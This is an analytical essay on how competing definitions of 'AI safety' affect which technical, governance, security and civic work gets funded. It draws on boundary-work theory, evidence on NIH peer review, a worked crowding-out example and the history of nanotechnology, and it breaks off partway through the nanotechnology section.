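# How definitions of AI safety affect which risk reduction work is funded

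## What counts as AI safety, and who pays for it

People who work in AI safety aim to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They work in universities, AI companies, government institutes, charities and campaign groups, and they disagree about which harms the field covers and which methods count as reducing them. This disagreement affects funding because anyone who gives grants, hires staff or selects conference papers under the heading "AI safety" has to decide what falls under it, and projects they exclude must find support elsewhere.

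AI safety took shape as a field in the mid-2010s, as companies put AI systems to practical use. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces its early focus on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, to Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on machines that might threaten humanity's existence. In *Alignment and Safety, Part One: What Is AI Safety?*, a founding research director at the UK's AI Security Institute recalls that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015, partly to gain legitimacy by including ordinary problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Some of them later promoted "AI existential safety" to narrow the focus again. By this account, which is one insider's memory, "AI safety" has since gone back to being shorthand for work on extinction risk, though people also use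 it for a larger set of concerns.

The AI ethics research community developed alongside AI safety and focuses on harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. It has its own conferences and more often studies the people whom AI systems affect. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's well-known *Gender Shades* (2018) compared how accurately commercial software classified the gender of faces across combinations of skin type and gender.

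### Four kinds of work

Technical work is research on AI models themselves, including alignment, interpretability (how a model turns inputs into outputs), robustness and evaluations. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), describes one project, "debate", which is a way to supervise a model that knows more than its supervisor. The supervisor asks the model a question, and a second system, often a copy of the model, challenges the answer while the model defends it. The supervisor then judges who won, which may be possible even when the supervisor can't judge the answer directly. Researchers can test such methods on a task where the model is better than the supervisor but worse than a human expert, who checks the result. Geoffrey Irving, one of three researchers who proposed debate in 2018, now leads Resolution, a new alignment organisation. Coefficient Giving's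 *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists the grant to Resolution as the foundation's largest ever for AI safety.

Governance work is research and practice on laws, standards, institutions, company policy and international agreements. For example, the International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from different countries to work on reducing risks from AI. The dialogues have received money from the US-based Packard Foundation, according to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* grant page.

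Security work protects AI systems from theft and attack, and protects society from the misuse of AI in areas such as hacking and biology. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first version of a data-centre standard for "Security Level 5", a term from a 2024 RAND Corporation report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Level 5 defences could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state hackers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants are contributing, including decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, and the plans cover guards and disloyal employees as well as software.

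Civic work covers public advocacy, organising, journalism, public deliberation and work with affected communities. Since November 2024 the non-profit ControlAI has briefed more than 150 UK parliamentarians on the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI, and over 100 lawmakers support its campaign. It also gives citizens tools for writing to their representatives. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the mailing list has over 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in the UK. The UK subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, but the assessment estimates that these won only five to ten of the parliamentary supporters. Most of the rest came from other efforts, mainly the briefings.

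ControlAI also drafted a bill against "artificial superintelligence", which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in parliament, as Out-Law News reported in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Drafting legislation is usually considered governance work. The four labels therefore classify activities better than organisations, and counting grants by recipient will put some of the money in the wrong category.

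### A broad definition and a narrower practice

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a definition that would include all of this. Under their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". Research on biased hiring software qualifies on the same terms as research on bioterrorism. The definition still excludes some valuable work. Algorithmic recourse, for example, gives people an explanation of a decision that went against them and sometimes a means to challenge it. It falls outside the definition when the aim is understanding and nobody expects the explanation to prevent future harm.

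Many AI safety researchers would probably agree with the Safety Conception if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that these researchers apply a narrower concept. The argument uses the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's *manifest* concept, which its members believe they are using, and its *operative* concept, which determines how they treat actual cases. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe two operative concepts that conflict with the manifest one. On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. They find this view in the AI Alignment Forum's statement of its purpose and in an introductory series by Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. On the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, and a project counts to the extent that it uses that discipline's methods,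 such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. This would exclude proposals to license models based on computing power, as well as the philosophical arguments about power-seeking machines from which much of the field grew.

The evidence here consists of quotations from papers, forum posts and mission statements. These are enough to establish that prominent people use the narrower concepts, but not how common that usage is or whether grantmakers follow it.

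The broad definition is preferable partly because it explains what the field's existing projects have in common. A philosopher asking whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power and an engineer building a detector for unusual inputs share no method, but both want to prevent harm. Most technical safety research also consists of experiments on existing models, and the techniques apply to both small and large harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is the text it was trained on. Researchers who study only the bomb-making instructions will miss this common cause.

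They also argue that the broad definition would lead to less harm. They imagine three research communities, each following a different conception of AI safety. In the community that follows the Safety Conception, projects compete on how much harm they can be expected to prevent, while in the other two, some projects are ruled out before anyone assesses their merits. Narrow definitions also reward researchers for how they describe their work. Two teams might run nearly identical experiments on a current model, but only the team that adds a premise about future systems would count as doing safety research. Most of the people who add that premise will already hold the narrow view.

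This practical argument is weaker than it looks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that their imagined community ranks projects by expected harm reduction, so no restricted ranking can do better. Real grantmakers have no common measure for unfair loan decisions and human extinction. They rely on rules of thumb and specialist staff, and a foundation that looks at one class of risk may judge it better than one that looks at everything. Another worry is that work on catastrophes would lose priority in a broader field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would keep its priority if it deserved it, but they suspect it would not. A reader who thinks extinction is fairly likely will not share that suspicion, and the disagreement is then about the size of the risks rather than the definition of AI safety.

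A borderline example is a project that measures whether months of conversation with a companion chatbot leave teenagers more anxious or dependent, and tests changes to the chatbot that might help. This clearly counts as AI safety under the Safety Conception. Under the Catastrophic Conception, it counts only if the team argues that its findings about emotional influence will carry over to far more capable systems. Under the Engineering Conception, whether work counts depends on its method, so a hazard analysis of the chatbot counts, but long interviews with its users probably don't.

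The reasons for the broad definition hold up well in this case. Excluding the study because it lacks a paragraph about the future does seem arbitrary, and what the team learned about manipulation might well apply to stronger models. But the Safety Conception doesn't help the grantmaker decide whether to fund this study or more research on debate. Funders differ on which work they include. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders in the field, the OpenAI Foundation includes AI's impact on young people in its programme on AI resilience. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risk.

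### Concept creep

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, the University of York researchers Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the concept of safety has been spreading, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field's concept is too narrow. Fearnley and Habli borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 for the gradual widening of ideas connected with harm. Horizontal creep extends a concept to new kinds of thing, and vertical creep extends it to milder versions of the old kind. For example, "bullying" in the 1970s meant intentional and repeated aggression by a more powerful child against a weaker one. It spread horizontally to adults in workplaces and to messages online, and vertically to acts that were unintended or happened once.

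The starting point for defining "safety" is safety science, the discipline behind the engineering of aircraft and nuclear plants. In this field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Industry standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, use this definition. Harm to health in safety science mainly means death, injury and severe psychological damage.

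Fearnley and Habli find two kinds of horizontal creep from that baseline. Governments and research institutes now discuss systemic injustices, such as discriminatory hiring and the erosion of democratic institutions, as safety problems, and others discuss human extinction as one. They find vertical creep in the growing concern with mood, loneliness and emotional wellbeing. The chatbot study would fall into this last category.

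Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat catastrophe as the field's traditional core and bias as a neglected concern. Fearnley and Habli treat both, including the risk of extinction, as late additions to an engineering idea. The difference comes from their starting points. Fearnley and Habli start with safety science because its meaning is fairly settled, regulators rely on it, and much AI safety research has inherited its methods. But many of the people who built AI safety as a field began with superintelligent machines and only later took an interest in car crashes, so their usage included extinction from the start. Fearnley and Habli's case that the term has expanded also rests on chosen examples, among them UK government papers and the EU's AI Act, with no count of how usage changed over the years.

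Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the widening is good or bad overall. It lets assessors notice more of the ways a system can hurt someone. It may also improve safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, because developers must now specify which harms they mean. But the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that its declaration had stretched safety to include "Pretty much all values under the sun". If every value is a matter of safety, people can no longer use the word to choose between projects or assign responsibility for them.

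Both diagnoses can be true, because officials can use "safety" more and more broadly in declarations while researchers and grantmakers still apply a narrow concept of it to proposals.

### Safety and security

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, the computer scientists Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety from security by whether the harm is intended. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

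Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference between guarding against accidents and guarding against attackers with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line might garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which Bob computes again and compares. The checksum catches accidental errors but doesn't stop Eve, who can alter the message and attach a new checksum to match. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob. The two problems look alike but need different tools. Similarly, a self-driving car can handle a downpour safely and still be open to remote hijacking. Lin and colleagues expect a clear distinction to help funding agencies and foundations direct money to each kind of risk.

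Misuse makes it harder to separate safety from security. If a chatbot makes a lonely user dependent because it is poorly designed, that is a safety failure, but if a fraudster manipulates the same chatbot into exploiting the same user, it is a security failure, even though the harm to the user may be the same. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* put malicious use under safety, which Lin and colleagues consider too broad. They accept that safety and security depend on each other, since an attacker who gets past a model's safeguards can turn a security breach into a safety failure.

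Researchers who measure the field must first decide which borderline work counts as AI safety, and they decide differently. The instructions for sorting papers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) exclude protection against traditional cybersecurity threats from AI safety and place AI governance under AI ethics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) defines safety to include securing highly capable systems against misuse, and describes its definitions as its main design decision. A standard for guarding model weights might therefore count as safety research in the second dataset but not the first.

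### Who pays

AI companies pay their own staff to study and protect their models, and contribute money or computing power to outside research, most of it technical. Governments also fund mainly technical research. The UK's Alignment Project, for example, offers grants of up to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute, which runs it.

Foundations fund the widest range of work. Coefficient Giving funds technical and security work, policy work and field-building (training programmes, fellowships and other efforts to enlarge the field). The OpenAI Foundation's interests include defences against biological and cyber threats. Individual donors fund what they believe in, sometimes including work that companies have little reason to support. Manifund reports that the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists liability laws, speed limits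 on AI and off-switches among his priorities. Donors with less to spend can choose individual projects on Manifund's platform.

These types of funder overlap. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. The Alignment Project pools contributions from foundations, several governments, and companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to the UK government's February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year.

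### The claim and its rival

Critics of the field argue that defining AI safety narrowly, as technical work on dangerous future models, leaves governance, security and civic work with less money than they would otherwise receive. The rival account is that the field has widened as it grew, with new money and new people bringing in work that its founders left aside. Bo and colleagues report some of both, writing that a technology-centred outlook sidelined AI's effects on society and that the field has since broadened in response to its critics. The two accounts are hard to tell apart while budgets are rising this fast, because civic work could receive a smaller share every year and still end up with several times the money it had before.

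## How a definition could steer money: the theory of boundary work

Philosophers long tried to say what separates science from other ways of seeking knowledge. Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory must be refutable by evidence, and Robert Merton pointed to the norms that scientists share, such as organised scepticism. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, instead asked how people draw the line in practice. For example, schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics.

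The sociologist Gieryn called it "boundary-work" when scientists describe science to the public in ways that mark other activities as non-science. They choose which characteristics of its methods, values or knowledge to mention. This can help them gain authority and career opportunities, deny both to rivals, and keep politicians from interfering in research. Gieryn examined one historical case for each goal.

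### Tyndall, the phrenologists and the Cold War

John Tyndall, a lecturer at the Royal Institution in London, wanted more public money for science. Victorian Britain had few posts for scientists, and the clergy and engineers stood in the way of more. The clergy had authority over how people explained nature. Governments asked the Church for national days of prayer against a cattle plague in 1865 and cholera in 1866, and in Ireland the Catholic Church refused to let its university teach the physical sciences. Engineers were an obstacle because many Britons believed that practical men had built the steam engine and the telegraph without help from scientists, and so saw little reason to pay for research.

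Tyndall described science as useful and based on facts anyone could check when he compared it with religion, but as theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. The second description was meant to win government money. William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often argued that industrialists would profit from useful research and could therefore pay for it. If science was also a form of high culture, which no manufacturer would fund, the government had a reason to pay. By 1914 public spending on civil research had reached £2 million, or 3.6% of all civil expenditure. Gieryn writes only that Tyndall's arguments seem to have helped, and a single case can't support a much stronger claim.

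The second case is closer to a dispute over grants, because both sides claimed to be scientists. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs, one for each faculty, such as benevolence or wit, and that they could judge a person's character from the bumps on the skull. Their best-known advocate in Edinburgh, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a scientist until at least 1820. Anatomists at the city's medical school and their allies wanted phrenology out of science, and the two sides argued about what science was:

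- On method, Combe said that phrenology rested on observation like any other science. The philosopher William Hamilton tested the claim that the cerebellum is larger in men than in women and reported the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science rather than an exact one, and Hamilton concluded that it was no science at all.
- On who should judge, Combe told audiences to examine nature for themselves. Hamilton asked for one practical anatomist willing to stake a reputation on phrenology.
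- On scope, Combe thought phrenology could settle religious and political questions. The anatomists wanted peace with the Church and said that such ambitions corrupted research.

The anatomists won, so Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic, the School of Arts refused phrenologists its lecture halls, and Combe failed to get a phrenology section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Some phrenological ideas still entered physiological psychology later, without Combe's involvement.

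The third case concerns autonomy. In 1982 officials in the Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific publication because they believed the Soviet military was exploiting American research. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied that universities produce basic knowledge, that the leaks came mostly from equipment sales and espionage, and that university research should therefore stay free of controls. This argument separated basic from applied science. The panel blurred that distinction when it discussed budgets, reminding legislators that American technology depends on basic research and hinting that the government was spending too little on it.

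Gieryn doesn't accuse any of these people of bad faith. Science is both practical and theoretical, so Tyndall could choose between true descriptions, and professional interests help explain his choice. Likewise, an AI safety researcher who tells a foundation that public campaigning isn't AI safety work may sincerely believe it, may be right, and still benefits if the foundation agrees. Gieryn expected boundary work between specialties within science as well as between science and non-science. His later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998) adds disputes over cold fusion and organic farming, and finds no stable criteria that separate science from non-science in all of them.

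Scientists in these cases draw boundaries around themselves, whereas a foundation draws them around other people. *Boundary Work among Groups, Occupations and Organizations* (Langley, Lindberg and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 160 articles and sorted boundary work into three kinds. Competitive boundary work is Gieryn's kind, in which a group seeks an advantage over others. In collaborative boundary work, people adjust the lines between them to get a job done together. In configurational boundary work, someone outside the groups arranges which activities belong together and which stay apart. A grantmaker who splits a budget into technical and policy programmes is doing configurational boundary work, and may have no stake in which looks more scientific.

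### "AI safety" as a boundary object

People also cooperate across boundaries without agreeing on what their shared terms mean. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied how this worked at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, between 1907 and 1939. Annie Alexander, heir to a sugar and shipping fortune, paid for the museum because she wanted a record of California's wildlife before it disappeared. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Amateur naturalists enjoyed collecting and cared about conservation, the university wanted prestige, and trappers wanted money. (Alexander complained that it was nearly impossible to persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which ruined the skull.)

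Many of these people shared the goal of preserving California's nature, and the museum could pay those who didn't, so they didn't also need to agree on the science. Grinnell gave collectors strict instructions for labelling specimens and recording where they found them, which they could follow without knowing any evolutionary theory. The museum's workers also relied on what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise. Groups define a boundary object loosely when they share it, and a group defines it precisely when working with it alone. California itself was a boundary object. Amateurs' maps of the state showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' maps showed ecological zones inside the same outline.

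Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, argues that "AI safety" is a boundary object too. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights used "safe" for systems whose risks, including discrimination, stay within acceptable limits in ordinary use. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, was mainly about models that might cause mass casualties or very large financial damage. A model could be safe by either document's standard but not by the other's. Yet President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI grouped civil rights, disruption to jobs, biosecurity and the monitoring of model training under safety, and Wang thinks the looseness of the word allowed people with these different concerns to collaborate. "Alignment" may work similarly, since *Mind the Gap!* finds subfields that share the term but differ in motivation and scope.

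Wang's examples show that people mean different things by safety, but that isn't quite enough to make it a boundary object. Star (2010), in *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière ! Réflexions sur l’origine d’un concept*, complained that scholars had seized on flexible meaning and neglected the rest of the concept, including the practical arrangements for shared work and the movement between loose and precise uses. The Berkeley collectors and biologists exchanged specimens and filled in the same forms. A civil rights lawyer and an interpretability researcher share a word in an executive order, but it is less clear what else they exchange.

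Movement between loose and precise uses of "AI safety" matters most for funding. A broad coalition may help raise money under the loose meaning, while a smaller group decides how to spend it under a precise one.

### How a new field gets established

A definition has little effect on anyone's income until a field has money and jobs to distribute. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) treat new fields as the work of movements, much like political ones. Such a movement has a programme for changing what researchers do. Other researchers find the programme contentious, and its success would redistribute attention and resources. Frickel and Gross propose that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with the prevailing ideas. It is more likely to succeed if it has access to funding and jobs, places where members can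 spend time with potential recruits, and a way of presenting its ideas that appeals to people already in the field.

AI safety fits this description well enough that one of its early organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, interviewed Frickel about the theory (Muehlhauser, 2014, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*). Frickel compared the theory to a recipe for organising experts, though one still under development, and suggested that academics who want to redirect their field might use it. He also said its weakness is that the evidence consists mostly of case studies, which describe single movements in detail but don't show how often movements with the same advantages fail.

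*Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* describes fields as arenas in which people compete over "who gets what". Incumbents have the most influence and tend to benefit from the rules. Challengers have less influence and usually follow the rules while they wait for an opportunity. Many fields also have internal bodies that oversee the rules, such as accreditors and trade associations. Fligstein and McAdam expect these bodies to protect incumbents even when they present themselves as neutral. A field's boundaries can also change quickly. American colleges normally compete in small groups of similar institutions, but a bill that threatened the tax status of all 2,500 would probably unite them for as long as the fight lasted.

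For AI safety, this theory suggests that well-funded technical groups would defend a narrow definition and campaigners would push for a broader one. It also suggests that the two sides would unite against a common threat, such as a government that wanted to stop funding safety altogether.

### From a definition to next year's grants

Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the boundaries of a discipline affect what researchers read, whom they collaborate with and whom the public treats as an expert. They expect stronger effects once journals, departments and funding bodies adopt those boundaries. The theories above suggest that a definition could affect funding in several steps. A funder's definition determines who is eligible, and the funder then looks for reviewers who know the eligible kind of work. The applicants those reviewers choose gain prestige, which attracts training places to their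 specialty. The trainees become applicants, and the funder awards next year's grants from among them. Any of these steps could fail separately, so each needs its own test.

| Link | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition to eligibility | A funder narrows its definition and starts turning away work it used to consider | Funders with narrow and broad definitions consider the same range of work |
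| Eligibility to choice of reviewers | After narrowing a call, a funder recruits more reviewers from the favoured specialty, and they score the same proposals differently from outsiders | The mix of reviewers stays the same, or reviewers from different specialties rank proposals alike |
| Reviewers' choices to prestige | People who barely win a grant later get more job offers and invitations than people who barely miss one | The two groups do equally well afterwards |
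| Prestige to training places | Programmes add places in a specialty after its researchers gain standing | Programmes follow job vacancies or student demand, whatever the specialty's standing |
| Training places to supply of applicants | People who barely get a place later apply for more grants in that specialty than people who barely miss one | Both groups apply equally often, or most applicants come from elsewhere |
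| Supply of applicants to next year's grants | A specialty's share of grants rises after it gains good applicants | The funder divides its money the same way whoever applies |

Definitions may have little practical effect on eligibility if applicants can relabel their work to fit them. For example, a team could add a premise about future systems to win a grant, then run the study it had always planned. Chemists and materials scientists had similar reasons to relabel their work when nanotechnology funding became available. Campaign groups would find this harder because it is difficult to present a petition as an experiment.

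The best evidence on reviewers comes from medicine, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keep records of many thousands of applications. *Steps towards equity in research* raises the concern that scientists on NIH review panels already have funding and may be less enthusiastic about topics such as public health. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Li identified closely related work by whether a reviewer had cited the applicant, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li explained that scientists tend to like their own fields and may benefit personally when similar research gets funded.

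Working in a reviewer's own field can also hurt an applicant. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers gave harsher evaluations to work closer to their own. Krisch, reporting on the 2016 study in *Tough Crowd*, likewise wrote that the harshest critics are often those who know the subject best. A panel of interpretability researchers might therefore be hard on interpretability proposals and generous to a governance project whose flaws they can't see. The make-up of an AI safety panel doesn't reliably show which way it will be biased.

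Reviewers are not always the reason a topic is funded less often. *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) examined 96,697 first-time NIH applications from 2011 to 2015 across 148 topics. Half of the applications from Black scientists fell into 15 topics, and the NIH funded 8.2% of all proposals on those topics, against 8.8% on the rest. Review panels selected a slightly larger share of the proposals on those 15 topics for full discussion (47.2% against 45.8%) and gave them nearly the same scores, although an earlier analysis had suggested that reviewers might dislike the topics.

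The NIH sends each application to one of 24 institutes and centres, which funded between about 6% and 15% of the applications they received. Proposals on the 15 topics more often went to institutes with low funding rates. Once Lauer and colleagues adjusted for those rates, the topics' disadvantage almost disappeared. Most of the funding gap between Black applicants and others remained, so the institutes' rates explain much less of that gap than of the gap between topics.

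A critic of AI safety funding could make the mistake that Lauer and colleagues corrected, by blaming reviewers for the effect of a small budget. Suppose a foundation rejects most civic proposals. Its reviewers may think the proposals are weak, or they may think them excellent but have only a small civic budget to spend. Replacing the reviewers would help only in the first case. In the second, the budget might still be small because of a boundary that the foundation's leaders drew before any reviewer read a proposal. Configurational boundary work therefore deserves as much attention as the kind Gieryn described.

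Evidence for the later links is thinner. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* notes that winning NIH money often counts towards tenure and promotion, which is one way grants raise a scientist's standing. On the link to next year's grants, *Publications as predictors of racial and ethnic differences in NIH research awards* found that earlier NIH grants were associated with winning a new one, while grants from other sources made no significant difference. If earlier success were only a sign of talent, other funders' grants should have predicted new NIH grants too. Perhaps scientists learn what a particular funder likes, or perhaps the NIH and other funders reward different work. Either would help a favoured specialty keep its lead.

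AI safety funders are smaller and less formal than the NIH. Some have a few staff members who know many applicants personally, and some approach people they would like to fund instead of waiting for proposals. That could make the links stronger, because one person's idea of the field can affect several of them at once. It also makes them easier to break, because a single grantmaker interested in civic work can look for it.

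A definition can cost someone money even if only part of the chain holds. If a funder refuses to consider civic work, civic groups lose that funder's grants immediately. The remaining links determine whether the loss grows over the years, as fewer people train for the work and fewer good proposals arrive. The funder might then cite the lack of good proposals to justify its narrow focus.

### What crowding out means

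One kind of work crowds out another when the second receives less money than it would have if funders had not favoured the first. The second's budget last year and its share of funding this year are both poor estimates of what it would have received.

In an invented example, funders split a pot of 100 in year 1 between technical work (60), governance work (30) and civic work (10). They then adopt a narrow definition, and the pot grows to 300, of which technical work gets 220. Civic work still gets 10, so its share falls from 10% to about 3%. Suppose the shares would have stayed the same under a broad definition. Civic work would then have received 10% of the pot, so whether the narrow definition left it with less money depends on how large the pot would have been under the broad one.

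| | Technical | Governance | Civic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Year 2 as it happened, narrow definition | 220 | 70 | 10 | 300 |
| Year 2 with a broad definition, pot of 300 | 180 | 90 | 30 | 300 |
| Year 2 with a broad definition, pot of 200 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 200 |
| Year 2 with a broad definition, pot of 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

If the pot would have reached 300 anyway, the narrow definition cost civic work and governance work 20 each. If it would have reached only 200, civic work lost 10 and governance work gained 10. If it would have stayed at 100, civic work lost nothing and governance work gained 40, because the narrow definition attracted money and part of it went to governance.

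If the pot under the broad definition is *P*, the narrow definition changes civic funding by 10 − 0.1*P* and governance funding by 70 − 0.3*P*. Civic work loses money when *P* is above 100, and governance work loses money when *P* is above about 233. The shares in year 2 are the same in every case, so they are not enough to determine whether crowding out occurred.

How a definition affects total funding is hard to guess. Some donors may give more readily to a field with a short list of technical problems, in which case the narrow definition brings money in. Others may stay away because the field seems to ignore harms they care about. If a broad definition would have raised 400 in total, the narrow one cost civic work 30, governance work 50 and even technical work 20. The old shares might also have changed anyway. If civic work would have received only 5% of a total of 300, its loss would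 be 5 instead of 20.

Funding from outside AI safety complicates this further. A civic group that AI safety funders turn away may find support from a foundation that funds work on democracy or labour rights, and might never have approached that foundation otherwise. A study that counted only AI safety grants would then record a loss, even though the group's total income could be unchanged.

The shares also depend on who does the sorting. *Whose Safety?* acknowledges that its narrow definition could itself produce some of its findings, and adds measures that don't rely on the safety label. A count of grants needs similar checks.

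### Boundaries that follow merit

The hardest objection to the boundary-work account of AI safety is that funders may have good reasons for defining the field as they do. The anatomists who shut Combe out were protecting their own positions, but they were also protecting medical students from phrenology's false claim that character can be read from the bumps on a skull. Similarly, technical work may get most of the money because it prevents more harm per dollar, or because researchers can tell sooner whether it is working. The funder's definition would then reflect a judgement about importance and tractability, and changing it would move money to worse projects.

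Both explanations predict that technical work gets the most money and that funders describe their field in technical terms. Both can be true at once, as Li's results suggest for medicine, where the benefits of reviewers' expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. A funder that replaced its specialists with neutral outsiders might therefore have ended up with worse research. Even if insiders favour their own kind of work, the money may still be well spent.

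It would help to compare the weakest technical projects that got funded with the best civic projects that were rejected. A funder guided only by merit would fund technical projects only until the last one did about as much good as the best unfunded civic project. If the best rejected civic projects regularly do more good than the weakest funded technical ones, something other than merit is keeping them out. Comparing the average technical grant with the average civic grant wouldn't reveal this, because the averages include projects that any sensible funder would support.

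It is hard to measure what a project achieved. Counting citations favours research over campaigning, and nobody can count the catastrophes that a grant prevented. Even within research, success after funding is ambiguous. *Does peer review choose the best science?* gives the example of a funder that ranks applicants by the prestige of their institutions without reading the proposals. If researchers at elite institutions produce more highly cited work in general, this funder will look like an excellent judge of science.

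The timing of changes in grants is another way to test the theory. Funders who follow merit should change their grants when they learn something new about a problem or a method. If grants shift instead when a foundation renames a programme or hires a director from a different specialty, and nobody has learned anything new about the work, the boundary is the better explanation. A shift after a change of name alone would be clearer evidence, because a new director may also bring new knowledge.

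The most direct test would be an experiment with paired proposals. All reviewers would read the same study plan, with the same team and budget, but half would see an added paragraph connecting the work to far more capable future systems. If the version with the paragraph did much better, the quality of the experiments could not explain the difference. Even then, some reviewers might reasonably take the paragraph as a sign of what the team would work on next.

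## What happened in nanotechnology, genomics and climate research

Other fields have argued over their definitions as public funding arrived, and some of these disputes are old enough that researchers have tracked what happened to the work the definitions excluded. Nanotechnology is the closest parallel to AI safety. Futurists made the term famous, partly by warning that the technology might destroy all life, and established scientists then won large budgets under the same name.

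### Two meanings of nanotechnology

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The book describes "molecular assemblers", tiny machines that would build products and copies of themselves by placing molecules precisely. Drexler expected assemblers to make goods cheaply and repair diseased cells, but warned that if they copied themselves without limit, they might consume the living world and leave only "gray goo". Drexler and a small group of engineers set up the Foresight Institute to educate the public about both possibilities. People now usually call their programme molecular manufacturing.

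*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) follows the US field from 1986 to 2005, drawing on interviews with 16 officials, lobbyists, scientists and futurists, 52 issues of Foresight's newsletter, 12 congressional hearings and nearly 600 news items. Most scientists who had heard of Drexler's idea thought it was science fiction, but some liked the word "nanotechnology". A second definition appeared in October 1987, when the UK's National Physical Laboratory offered funding for nanotechnology, which it defined as making and measuring things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. By that definition, a chemist who studies the particles in sunscreen works in nanotechnology.

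Defining nanotechnology by size suited American scientists who were short of money. In the late 1990s the National Institutes of Health were on course to double their budget in five years, while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that a nanotechnology initiative was a way to get the public and Congress excited about the physical sciences. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. Public funding for nanotechnology research grew tenfold by 2005, in the European Union as well as the US.

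Advocates of the Initiative adopted Drexler's promises but left out the assemblers. Clinton's speech credited the physicist Richard Feynman, whose 1959 lecture on arranging atoms had been largely forgotten until Drexler drew attention to it again. *Bridging the Gaps* (López, 2004) compared Drexler's book with a volume co-edited by the Initiative's director, Mihail Roco, and found that both use techniques from science fiction to connect today's laboratories with a transformed world. The chemist Richard Smalley, the scientists' most visible spokesman, firmly opposed the idea of assemblers but still thought that chemistry at this scale "may make even Drexler blush".

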